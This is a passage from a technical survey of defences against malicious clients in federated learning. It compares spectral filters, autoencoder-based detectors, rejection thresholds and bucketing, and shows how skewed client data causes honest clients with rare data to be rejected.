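Zhu and colleagues instead bound the distance between the filtered average $\hat\mu$ and the true mean $\mu$ of honest updates. With $n$ clients, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor:

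$$\lVert \hat\mu - \mu \rVert \lesssim \sigma\left(\frac{\sqrt{e}}{1-2e} + \sqrt{\frac{p\log(p/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The term with $\sqrt{e}$ is the error the attack adds, and it doesn't grow with the size of the model. Under the same assumptions, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can have error that grows like $\sigma\sqrt{ep}$, which is a thousand times $\sigma\sqrt{e}$ for a model with a million parameters. The other term is mostly ordinary sampling error, which a plain average of honest updates also has.

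The result requires an honest majority, honest data that are IID across clients, and a known limit $\sigma^2$. Zhu and colleagues then show that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, with one bowl-shaped minimum, the trained model ends up close to the best one. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, they limit how far the final loss can be above the minimum. For non-convex losses, which are usual for neural networks, they show only that the gradient becomes small in at least one round. None of these results covers backdoors, since a model close to the right one can still contain a backdoor.

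The guarantee is also very loose at the scale of a neural network. With a million parameters, 100 clients, 20% of them malicious and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold in the theorem is about 3.7 million $\sigma^2$. In the toy model, the top variance among 100 honest clients is only about 10,000$\sigma^2$. The 20 attackers would have to shift their updates by about 4,800$s$ to trigger the filter. That is nearly five times an honest update's usual distance from the mean, so a simple length check would catch them first.

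In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues set the variance limit by hand and ran the filter separately on blocks of 1,000 parameters. Splitting the parameters reduces computation, but the server may then reject a client's values in one block and accept them in the next, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole update. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 on IID MNIST and Fashion-MNIST data, the filter did consistently well against six attacks, while each older rule failed against at least one. A variant that first averaged clients in random buckets did worse, despite its better theoretical bound.

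### A guarantee for clients with different data

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, drop the assumption of IID data. They require only that each honest client's gradient stay within a distance $\kappa$ of the global gradient, and that the random choice of training examples add limited variance $\sigma^2$. Fewer than a quarter of the clients in a round may be malicious. (They had already analysed the same kind of filter without local training between rounds, as Data and Diggavi (2020) describe in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*.)

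When every client takes $H$ training steps on batches of $b$ examples, the filtered average differs from the average of a large set of honest clients by at most a constant times $\sigma_0\sqrt{e+e'}$, where

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{25H^2\sigma^2}{b\,e'}\left(1 + \frac{4p}{3n}\right) + 28H^2\kappa^2$$

and $e'$ is a small margin that the analysis needs. Larger batches reduce the error from random sampling, but nothing in the algorithm reduces $\kappa$. With strong label skew, $\kappa$ is large, and the filter can reject every client with a rare class without violating the bound.

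The guarantee also needs many clients. The probability that it fails in one round is at most $\exp(-e'^2(1-e)n/16)$. With 100 clients ($n$), 15% of them malicious ($e$) and a margin of 10% ($e'$), this bound is 95%, which is almost no guarantee. With 10,000 clients, the bound is 0.5%. Data and Diggavi have in mind servers that sample thousands of clients per round. If each client computes gradients on its whole dataset rather than a sample of it, the guarantee holds with certainty.

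Once attackers make up half of the clients or more, the server can no longer tell from variance which clients to trust. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) handles that case with a small clean dataset. The server uses it to estimate the average in the few directions with suspiciously high variance and relies on the clients for all other directions.

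### FedCut counts groups with eigenvalues

Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *FedCut*, use eigenvalues to find groups of clients instead of a direction of high variance. Their server builds a graph in which every client's update is a node. The strength of the link between two updates is

$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how close two updates must be to count as similar. At a distance of $\tau$ the link is 0.61, and at $3\tau$ it is only 0.01. The server divides each link by the square root of the product of its two clients' total link strengths. It then cuts the graph into groups along its weakest links. The full method also links updates from different rounds, so that it can use consistent behaviour over time.

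As in other spectral clustering, the server chooses the number of groups from the largest gap between eigenvalues, but in this rescaled table each separate group produces an eigenvalue of 1 instead of 0. If seven honest clients, two colluding attackers and one lone attacker form three completely separate groups, three eigenvalues are 1 and the server makes three groups. K-means with two groups would have to merge two of them.

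Gu and colleagues prove that this count works when honest updates lie close together and malicious ones are far away. They also consider attackers who send almost identical updates within the spread of the honest ones. More than half of the eigenvalues are then close to 1, apparently because a scale fine enough to pick out the copies makes each honest client look like its own group. FedCut treats a count this high as a sign of the attack, but honest clients with very different data might also look like many separate groups and produce a high count.

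On Fashion-MNIST, FedCut lost less than 3% of its performance under each of eight attacks, one of which Gu and colleagues designed themselves. DnC and k-means each lost more than 10% under three of those attacks.

DnC failed against attackers who sent random noise, probably because it uses only one direction per pass. Independent noise vectors point in many directions, so some can score low on that one and survive, and DnC doesn't limit the length of the updates it accepts. Zhu and colleagues' filter would compute a new direction after each round of reweighting. DnC also failed against an attack that had lowered its accuracy by at most 3.0 points in its designers' tests, although those tests used other datasets.

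### SpectralKrum learns from past rounds

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) estimates the directions of normal updates by applying PCA to the last 50 averaged updates. The server projects each new update onto the resulting components and uses Krum's rule to select clients whose projections lie close to their neighbours. It then removes any selected client with too much of its update outside the components and averages the remaining updates.

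The default settings are inconsistent. The server discards the shortest tenth and the longest tenth of the stored averages, and the 40 that remain can't provide the 50 components the method requires. According to the paper, the server should use the coordinate-wise median whenever there are too few components, which would be every round under these settings. The results differ from those of the median, so the software presumably uses fewer components.

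The threshold for the final check also looks too strict. It comes from past averages, which contain less noise than a single client's update and which the server already used to fit the components, so many honest clients could exceed it.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with severe skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). Two of the ten clients in each round were malicious. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all training rounds. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

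| Defence | No attack | Label flipping | Reversed updates | Attack designed for spectral filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| "DnC-PMF" | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 39.6 |

SpectralKrum beats the geometric median against the attack designed for spectral filters. But DnC-PMF did better than SpectralKrum in all seven settings, including no attack, so the paper is wrong to claim that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds it against such attacks. Multi-Krum did better than SpectralKrum in six settings and was practically equal in the seventh, and it took 8 milliseconds per round to SpectralKrum's 1,312. Strangely, SpectralKrum was also more accurate under most attacks than without one. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no consistent advantage when malicious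 updates stay within the normal components, as in label flipping.

The DnC-PMF results are not evidence about DnC. Tripathi and colleagues credit this variant to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, whose paper doesn't contain it. They also cite that paper with the wrong title and conference, and in one passage they describe DnC as an attack.

### Spectral Sentinel and the shape of noise

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, looks at all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, not just the largest. If updates consist of independent noise, the eigenvalues follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which ends at

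$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

An eigenvalue beyond this edge suggests that several clients' updates share a direction. The server compares the eigenvalues with the curve and looks for attackers if the fit is poor or if too many eigenvalues lie beyond the edge. To save memory, it uses a compressed version of the updates.

This is a sensible test for structure in the updates, but honest updates generally don't follow the law when client data differ greatly, although Mishra claims they do. Differences in client data can create large eigenvalues with no attacker present. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) shows that with ten classes and label skew, honest updates spread mainly along nine directions, any of which could look like an attack.

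The paper also inverts the ratio in the formula, using $n/p$ instead of $p/n$. With 100 clients and a million parameters, this puts the edge at 1.02$\sigma^2$ instead of about 10,200$\sigma^2$. The published algorithm also relies on an undefined function to get from a suspicious eigenvalue to a list of malicious clients.

Mishra reports a mean accuracy of 78.4% over 12 attacks with 40% of clients malicious, compared with 63.4% for the best older defence. These numbers are hard to trust. Four different defences, including FLAME, average exactly 63.4%, and four others average exactly 58.4%. The reported false positive rate is 2.0% at every share of malicious clients from 10% to 49%. According to the abstract, the method works on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest one tested has 345 million. Mishra gives the memory for that model's full covariance matrix as 28 gigabytes,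 but the matrix would have about $10^{17}$ entries and need hundreds of petabytes.

The references have problems too. Mishra cites the DnC paper for Fall of Empires, an attack by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta. The idea behind Spectral Sentinel is worth testing on IID data, but there will be no reliable evidence that it works until someone reproduces the experiments.

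## How does reconstruction error from an autoencoder flag a client?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. If the server trains it on normal updates, the network rebuilds similar updates well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an update is unusual. Most spectral filters compute their directions from the round they filter, but an autoencoder can learn in advance what normal updates look like, even from data outside the federation.

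### Compressing and rebuilding an update

The encoder $f$ turns an update $x$ into a short code, and the decoder $g$ turns the code back into a full vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the total reconstruction error over all training examples:

$$\mathrm{Err}(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

The code is too short to store every possible update exactly, so the network has to use patterns that the training examples share. In the toy round, the two coordinates of every honest update, such as (0.9, 0.3), add up to 1.2. The encoder can therefore store just their difference, and the decoder can still recover both coordinates exactly.

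The malicious update (−0.2, 1.0) has a difference of −1.2. The decoder builds (0, 1.2) from that difference, which gives an error of 0.08. The overlong update (10, 2) has an error of about 58. But (5.0, −3.8) is far from every honest update and still has an error of 0, because its coordinates also add up to 1.2.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the code. For each number $j$ in the code, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

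$$\mathrm{Err}(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The penalty is 0 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and it rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2. The decoder has to handle a range of nearby codes, so it learns what a whole region of normal updates looks like.

The penalty can also dominate training. In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) found that their inputs gave such small reconstruction errors that training mainly reduced the penalty, and the resulting code did not depend on the input. To prevent this, they start with no penalty and gradually increase its weight.

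### A detector trained on public data

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, use a VAE whose encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 500 units, with a code of 100 numbers. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the same kind of model centrally on public data and save its weights after every step.
2. Shorten each saved vector of weights by keeping a random sample of its coordinates.
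3. Train the VAE on the shortened vectors.
4. In each federated round, shorten what each client sends and compute its reconstruction error.
5. Reject every client whose error is above the round's mean, and average the rest.

As in DnC, random sampling saves computation but misses any change outside the sample.

The experiments used 100 clients per round. In untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 of them were malicious and either flipped the signs of what they sent or added random noise to it. In the backdoor tests, 20 were malicious on MNIST and 30 on the other datasets. Each MNIST client had mostly pictures of two digits, and each Sentiment140 client had one Twitter user's posts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious clients caught with the share of rejected clients that were malicious.

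| Dataset and model | Added noise | Flipped signs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FEMNIST, convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment140, recurrent network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Under untargeted attacks, the detector produced the most accurate model in every setting, ahead of Krum and the geometric median. It worked even when half the clients were malicious.

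The score of 0.87 for backdoors on FEMNIST could mean that the filter rejected all 30 malicious clients and about nine honest ones, or that it rejected no honest clients but missed about seven malicious ones. Those missed clients could keep a backdoor working. The backdoor clients adjusted their updates so that averaging would not cancel the attack, which probably made them easier to detect.

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker's small changes do little damage and large ones are easy to detect. Their supporting theorem is about linear regression, where the damage depends on the size of the change and the attackers' share of the average. The argument is reasonable for untargeted poisoning, but it doesn't show that a backdoor needs a large change.

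### Why the mean is a poor threshold

A server that rejects every client whose error is above the mean will reject at least one client in every round, even if all are honest, unless all the errors are equal. If the errors are symmetric around the mean, it rejects half the clients. If they have a long upper tail, it rejects fewer, about 37% for an exponential distribution. Ben Ghali and colleagues warn that a mean threshold rejects almost half the clients when nobody attacks.

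Li and colleagues found a negligible loss of performance when they ran their method with only honest clients. This is consistent with the warning, because an average over half of 100 honest clients can still be close to the average over all of them. The result doesn't show how many clients the server rejected, or whether it rejected the same ones every time.

Other thresholds reject fewer honest clients but can miss attackers. The table compares four rules on three invented rounds of ten clients. One round has no attack, and its errors are spread symmetrically between 0.8 and 1.2. The other two rounds each have three malicious clients and seven honest ones, whose errors are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

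| A client is rejected if its error is | No attack | Malicious errors 3, 3, 3 | Malicious errors 3, 3, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above the mean | Rejects five honest clients | Catches all three | Catches only the 50 |
| more than two standard deviations above the mean | Rejects nobody | Catches nobody | Catches only the 50 |
| more than three median deviations above the median | Rejects nobody | Catches all three | Catches all three |
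| above a gap wider than 30% of the range | Rejects nobody | Catches all three | Catches only the 50 |

A single extreme error raises the mean, the standard deviation and the range, so it can hide weaker attackers, just as an extreme update can distort k-means clustering. It affects the median much less. The median deviation in the third rule is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, this rule rejects only about 2% of honest clients. *TinyGuard* (2026), which scores clients by simple statistics of their updates instead of an autoencoder, builds its threshold from the median and the median deviation. Such a rule requires most clients to be honest, because otherwise the median can be a malicious client's error.

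Ben Ghali and colleagues proposed the gap rule, in which the server sorts the errors and accepts clients from the lowest error upwards until it reaches a gap wider than 30% of the range. In tests on skewed MNIST and Fashion-MNIST data with 30% of clients malicious, the rule caught every client that made an untargeted attack and rejected no honest ones. Without an attack, it rejected less than 1% of honest clients. Each test used one kind of attack, so none included the mixture of strong and weak attackers that defeats the rule in the table.

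They also tested two backdoor attacks on each dataset, but two of the four attack-dataset combinations barely worked even without a defence. In the other two, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 95.4% to 0.2% and from 100% to 0.3%.

The server can also avoid a threshold by giving suspicious clients less weight. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, the forerunner of the VAE method, multiply each client's usual weight by $1/A^2$, where

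$$A = \frac{1 + \mathrm{Err}(x)}{1 + \text{lowest error in the round}}$$

They then rescale the weights to sum to one. If the lowest error is 0.1 and a malicious client's error is 10, the formula cuts the malicious client's weight, relative to that of the client with the lowest error, by a factor of 100. If the two errors are 0.001 and 0.1, also a hundredfold difference, the malicious client keeps 83% of its relative weight. The formula therefore works only if the errors are on a suitable scale.

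### Training on outside data or on what clients send

A detector trained on outside data doesn't need an honest majority to learn what is normal, because no client contributes to its training. The threshold may still depend on the clients in the round, for example if it is the mean of their reconstruction errors. If most clients are malicious, their errors raise the mean, and some malicious clients may fall below it.

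The outside data must also resemble the clients' data. The 2020 experiments used the test portions of the clients' own three datasets as public data, which is about as close a match as is possible in practice. A company with public photographs whose clients have medical scans would get a much worse match. The central training run should also start from the same initial weights as the federation, since neural networks that start from different random weights can reach very different parameters even on the same data. Ben Ghali and colleagues do this by training a copy of the initial global model on as few as 250 images.

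The 2019 detector needs no outside data. The server trains an ordinary autoencoder on local models that clients sent before detection began. The autoencoder uses 3,000 random coordinates from the last convolutional layer, about a third of that layer's weights. On FEMNIST, with six of 20 clients malicious in each round, rejecting clients whose reconstruction error was above the mean gave almost the same accuracy as training without attackers.

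This approach is risky if attackers are active from the start, because the autoencoder then learns to reconstruct their updates too. Li and colleagues don't test that case. Even an honest majority wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since the autoencoder's code can represent several patterns and training favors learning any pattern that reduces the total error.

A server can use an autoencoder without training it. According to Ben Ghali and colleagues, the FedCVAE defence subtracts the geometric median from each client's shortened vector and feeds the result to an untrained network, which reproduces inputs near zero with little error. The error therefore seems to measure mostly the client's distance from the median, which the server could calculate directly.

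A separately trained detector isn't always necessary. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) screens updates to language models using only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The server compares each client's changes to these layers with the median of the latest changes from all clients seen so far. It then tests whether the results fit one group or two better, so it can accept every client if one group fits better. With 200 clients, 40% of them trained on false target words, the method gave better predictions than all six rival defences on three types of language model. It assumes that attackers don't imitate honest changes to those layers.

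### PCA is the linear case

*SecureFed* (2025) lists autoencoders and PCA side by side as ways to shorten updates for detection. They are closely related. Suppose the encoder and decoder can only multiply and add, and the server has subtracted the average from every update. The best code of $k$ numbers then holds the update's positions along $k$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \ldots, u_k$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

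$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_j \cdot x)^2 + \mathrm{Err}(x)$$

The lengths of the updates are fixed, so minimizing the total error means maximizing the total squared position along the directions, which the first $k$ principal components do. A non-linear autoencoder can also follow curved patterns, but the equation still shows how its signal differs from a spectral filter's. The spectral filter rejects clients with a large position along the main direction, while the autoencoder rejects clients with a large remainder outside the directions it has learned.

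The two can disagree completely. The table gives both scores for the toy round, using one principal component computed from all five updates.

| Update | Squared position along the component | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2), sent by two honest clients | 0.083 | 0.000002 |
| (0.9, 0.3), honest | 0.022 | 0.0008 |
| (1.1, 0.1), honest | 0.183 | 0.0007 |
| (−0.2, 1.0), malicious | 1.331 | 0.00003 |

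The spectral score exposes the malicious client, but the client's reconstruction error is tiny because its own update largely determined the component. A threshold set at the mean error, 0.0003, would reject two honest clients and keep the malicious one. An autoencoder trained only on the four honest updates would have an error of 0.08 for the malicious client and 0 for the others, so whether reconstruction error reveals this attack depends on the training data.

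In a larger round, many similar attackers can have the same effect. Together they may add enough variance for the autoencoder to learn their common shift as one of its directions. The attack then triggers a spectral filter but barely raises the reconstruction error. A long code makes this easier because the shift can be any of the directions the code holds, not just the main one. The 2019 detector's narrowest layers have 32 units.

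A lone attacker adds much less variance, so the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a moderate shift as a direction, and most of the shift will remain in the reconstruction error. Independent random noise is also hard to compress, since each attacker's noise points in a different direction. This may explain why noise was the easiest attack for the VAE to detect, with an F1 score of 1.00 on all three datasets, although DnC missed it in Gu and colleagues' tests.

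A server could check both signals, as SpectralKrum does using its own method. It should use a separate threshold for each, because their sum is only the squared length of the centred update.

### FedNIA and reactions to noise

In *FedNIA*, Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025) apply an autoencoder to the neuron outputs of a client's model instead of its weights. In each round, the server generates 100 random-noise inputs, runs them through the global model and records each neuron's average output. It trains the autoencoder on these averages, with a separate part for each layer so that large layers don't outweigh small ones. The server then runs the same noise through each client's model and measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs that model's averages.

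The server needs no real data for this. Clients can't alter the global model used as the reference in the current round, but they can influence later references if the filter accepts their updates. The published algorithm gives the autoencoder only one average vector per round to learn from. A network trained on so little can learn to return almost the same vector for any input, and the error would then mostly measure how far a client's reactions are from the global model's.

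FedNIA rejects clients whose errors are more than two standard deviations above the mean. Hallaji and colleagues justify the rule with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie that far above its mean:

$$\Pr(\mathrm{Err} \ge \text{mean} + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}) \le \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2}$$

For $\lambda = 2$ the limit is 20%. It also applies to the errors within a single round, so the server always rejects fewer than a fifth of the clients. The experiments had 50 clients and up to ten attackers. At most nine clients can be above the threshold, so when there are ten attackers, at least one gets through in each round, however well the autoencoder works. If all ten had the same error, the server would catch none of them, as in the middle column of the threshold table.

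In the reported results, FedNIA still ranked first against every type of attack on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Its lead over a robust-median method against backdoors was not statistically significant, nor was its lead over FLAME against label flipping. At the highest share of attackers, removing some of them may have been enough for a good result, or most of FedNIA's advantage may come from the other tested settings.

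Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 would raise the limit to 50%, but in the tests it caused more false rejections. On EMNIST without an attack, FedNIA learned more slowly than plain averaging at first but later matched it. Hallaji and colleagues list extreme differences in client data and more advanced attackers as open problems. The attackers in their adaptive test didn't know how the defence worked.

### Comparing the codes instead of the errors

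Two defences for intrusion detection, where the shared model detects attacks in network traffic, use an autoencoder but do not use its reconstruction error. *Fed-LSAE* (2024) compresses each model's penultimate layer to a code, uses CKA to measure how similar the code is to the global model's, and divides the clients into an honest and a malicious group. It reports about 98% on all performance metrics in tests on two datasets of traffic from connected devices.

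PenTiDef, the defence of Phan and colleagues, compresses and compares the same layer, then uses k-means to form two groups and keeps the larger one. A network of machines that share a ledger does this instead of a central server. The compressed code holds what the autoencoder has learned to keep, so these methods are closer to clustering on a PCA plot than to looking for a large reconstruction error. Attackers whose pattern the autoencoder has learned may therefore still stand out. But these methods miss anything the code leaves out, and k-means forms two groups even if every client is honest.

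The table gives the range of scores for PenTiDef and two earlier defences across four untargeted attacks and two traffic datasets. Phan and colleagues don't specify which performance metric they used. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, and the model only had to separate normal traffic from attack traffic.

| Defence | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56–0.71 | 0.37–0.44 |
| FLARE | 0.88–0.96 | 0.84–0.92 |
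| FedCC | 0.87–0.96 | 0.83–0.92 |
| PenTiDef | 0.92–0.97 | 0.88–0.95 |

All three defences help a lot, and PenTiDef has a small lead. FedCC compares the same layer without an autoencoder, so PenTiDef's lead could come from the autoencoder's compression. In one attack on IID data, honest clients' similarity scores under PenTiDef were mostly above 0.8 and malicious clients' scores were mostly below 0.6, while FedCC's scores showed no clear gap. On non-IID data, honest clients' scores under PenTiDef fell by about 0.1, which narrows the gap.

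However, the published scores are not precise enough to show that PenTiDef has a small lead over FedCC. For one attack on non-IID data with 40% of clients malicious, PenTiDef scores 0.89 in one table and 0.95 in another, apparently with the same type of network. That difference is about as large as its typical lead. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested PenTiDef against attackers who work together or adapt to the defence.

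## What happens when honest clients hold different kinds of data?

When honest clients hold different mixes of classes, their updates can form several groups even if nobody is attacking. The number of groups then no longer shows whether there is an attack, and a client with rare data can look exactly like an outlier. If the filter rejects that client in every round, the model never learns from the data that only that client holds.

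### One gradient per class

Bao and He explain why label skew produces groups. Suppose clients differ only in their mix of classes, so that one client's cat pictures are much like another's. Let $\gamma_z$ be the gradient that examples of class $z$ would produce on their own, and let $p_{iz}$ be the share of class $z$ in client $i$'s data. The client's expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \sum_{z=1}^{c} p_{iz}\,\gamma_z$$

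With two classes, all expected gradients lie on the line segment between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. With three, they lie in a triangle. With $c$ classes, they lie in a space of at most $c-1$ dimensions because the class shares sum to one, so with ten classes honest updates spread mainly along nine directions. If a client has only one class, its expected gradient is at a corner, and clients with similar mixes of classes have expected gradients that are close together.

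The formula is exact only for a single gradient. In federated averaging, a client takes many training steps, and each step depends on the ones before it, so the client's update is only roughly a mixture. Differences within a class, such as handwriting style, also add directions that the formula leaves out.

### One client in three filters

Suppose ten honest clients train a model to recognise cats, dogs and owls. For simplicity, assume the three class gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the entries of each client's update are the shares of its data in each class.

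| Clients | Cats | Dogs | Owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six "cat clients" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three "dog clients" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One "owl client" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

K-means with two groups puts the dog clients and the owl client together, which gives a total squared distance of 1.26. The other natural splits, with the owl client alone or the dog clients alone, both give 1.44. A filter that keeps the larger group then rejects four honest clients.

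FLAME's density rule requires a group of at least six clients. The cat clients already form one, so the server rejects the same four clients. Raising the minimum would add the dog clients to the group first, because their cosine distance from the cat clients is 0.53. The owl client would always join last, because its distance from every other client is 1.

DnC, the spectral filter of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, scores each client by its squared position along the first principal component. When the server uses all the parameters, each cat client scores 0.10, each dog client 0.14 and the owl client 0.55. If the server assumes there is one attacker, it rejects only the owl client.

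| Filter | Clients accepted | Class shares in the average update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 54% cats, 36% dogs, 10% owls |
| K-means with two groups | 6 | 80% cats, 20% dogs |
| FLAME's density rule | 6 | 80% cats, 20% dogs |
| DnC with one assumed attacker | 9 | 60% cats, 40% dogs |

### What the model loses

If this happens in every round, the model learns to almost never predict "owl", because none of the accepted clients has owl images and their updates all lower the output layer's bias for that class. If owls make up 1% of the test images, getting every owl wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

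Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured a loss of this kind with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit in MNIST rarer than the one before and split the data by class. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median, 82.6% for the geometric median, and 89.9% for Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy below 90% here means the model learned only the two or three most common digits. On IID data, all three robust rules reached at least 97.7%.

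Bao and He measured the damage class by class. Again with no attackers, they gave most clients data from only a few classes and recorded the largest fall in recall (the share of a class's examples that the model recognises) for any class, compared with plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates close to their neighbours, lowered overall accuracy on MNIST by only 1.4 percentage points, but it lowered recall for one digit by 20.1 points. The rule would probably have seemed harmless from main-task accuracy alone.

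### Why a cleverer rule can't fully solve this

If a malicious client replaced the owl client and also sent (0, 0, 1), the server would receive the same ten vectors. It should keep the owl client's update and reject the malicious one, but it can't tell from that round's updates which of the two it has received. Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious and honest gradients have a mean squared distance of up to $\zeta^2$ from their average. Then for any training algorithm, however long it runs, there is a case in which the squared gradient norm at the final model is at least a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$.

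*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) includes a proof step showing that a defense can introduce error even when there are no attackers. A common definition of robustness requires the server's result to be close to the average of any group large enough to be all the honest clients, with an allowed error proportional to the spread within that group. Suppose a rule meets this definition for up to 20 attackers among 100 clients, and 80 clients send 0 while 20 send 1. The 80 have no spread, so the rule must return exactly 0. If all 100 clients are honest, the right answer is 0.2, and the rule has ignored 20 of them. A rule that protects against more attackers must therefore ignore a larger honest minority in cases like this.

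Karimireddy and colleagues show that their lower bound can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training succeeds, which makes malicious ones easier to spot. This seems less helpful for an honest client that the server has rejected from the start. The model never fits that client's data, so its updates probably stay large and unusual.

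### How skew helps the attacker

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 while raising the fraction of each client's images that came from one designated class. At low fractions, the filter admitted only honest clients, but in very non-IID settings it did not detect the poisoned models. The full system still kept the backdoor success rate at 0% throughout, and main-task accuracy fell only from 91.9% at a fraction of 0.6 to 91.0% at 1.0, where each client has a single class.

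These results are better evidence about FLAME's clipping and noise than about its filter. They also come from one round of training on a model that had nearly converged, so they don't show what happens when the server rejects the same clients for hundreds of rounds. In the paper's usual setup of 100 clients, a fraction of 1.0 would give each class about ten clients. FLAME's minimum group of 51 could then leave out as many as four whole classes, but one such round would hardly hurt a model that has already learned all ten.

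Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to stronger noise, which they say FLAME adds because its filter missed some poisoned models. But their algorithm sets the noise level from the median length of all updates, including those the filter rejects. The stronger noise seems more likely to come from clients with skewed data, whose updates are longer.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied how much clients' data differed on MNIST and on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. In their tests, 20% of clients were malicious and could not see the honest updates. As the share of each client's data from its main class rose from 0.1 to 0.9, all five attacks they tested reduced the accuracy of models trained with Multi-Krum or the median by more. Their explanation is that when honest updates are widely spread, a malicious update can do more harm before it looks unusual. Neither rule is a clustering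 filter, so this is only indirect evidence about clustering, but the explanation should carry over because it depends only on the honest updates.

Non-IID data also helps simpler attacks. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five of 20 clients relabel the digit 5 as 8 and then train as usual, without adjusting their updates to avoid detection. Existing robust rules withstood this attack on IID data but failed on non-IID data.

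### Averaging small random groups first

One remedy is to make the updates more alike before the server compares them. In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the clients, splits them into small groups of $s$, averages the updates within each group and passes only the averages to the robust rule. This divides the variance between honest inputs by about $s$.

If the server pairs the owl client with a cat client, their average is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). This average is 0.65 from the other cat clients, half the owl client's own distance of 1.30. The owl client also gets a new partner each round, so it has a better chance of being accepted in at least some rounds.

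The table shows percent accuracy on MNIST with and without pairing. The first two columns are for the test with rare digits and no attackers. In the other two, classes were equally common but split across clients, and five of the 25 clients were malicious, all copying the same honest client.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Copying | Copying, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
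| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Pairing improves every robust rule, by up to 16 percentage points. Plain averaging still performs best of the four in both tests, because copied updates are harmless in themselves and only shift the balance between classes. The robust rules amplify that shift by favouring whatever is most common.

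The drawback of grouping is that one malicious client contaminates its whole group. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, random pairing contaminates about 36% of the pairs on average and up to 40% in the worst case. With random groups of four, about 60% contain an attacker, so honest groups are no longer the majority. The server also can't tell which member of a rejected group was responsible, so a filter that keeps records on individual clients gets little useful information.

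Mixing can make attacks much more damaging. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested an earlier version of the method, which Karimireddy and colleagues say performs identically, on the handwriting data in FEMNIST. When attackers knew the honest updates, the most damaging attack against the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by 29.7 percentage points without mixing and 81.2 with it.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing may not reduce the differences in a given round, since the shuffle may group similar clients together. It instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. This gave consistently smaller errors in estimating the honest average, but it could be worse for rare data. If the server allows for one attacker in the owl example, it replaces each client's update with the average of the nine closest updates, including the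 client's own. The owl client is the farthest from all the others, so its update appears only in its own average, and its weight in the round falls from 10% to about 1%.

### Fitting the space of honest mixes

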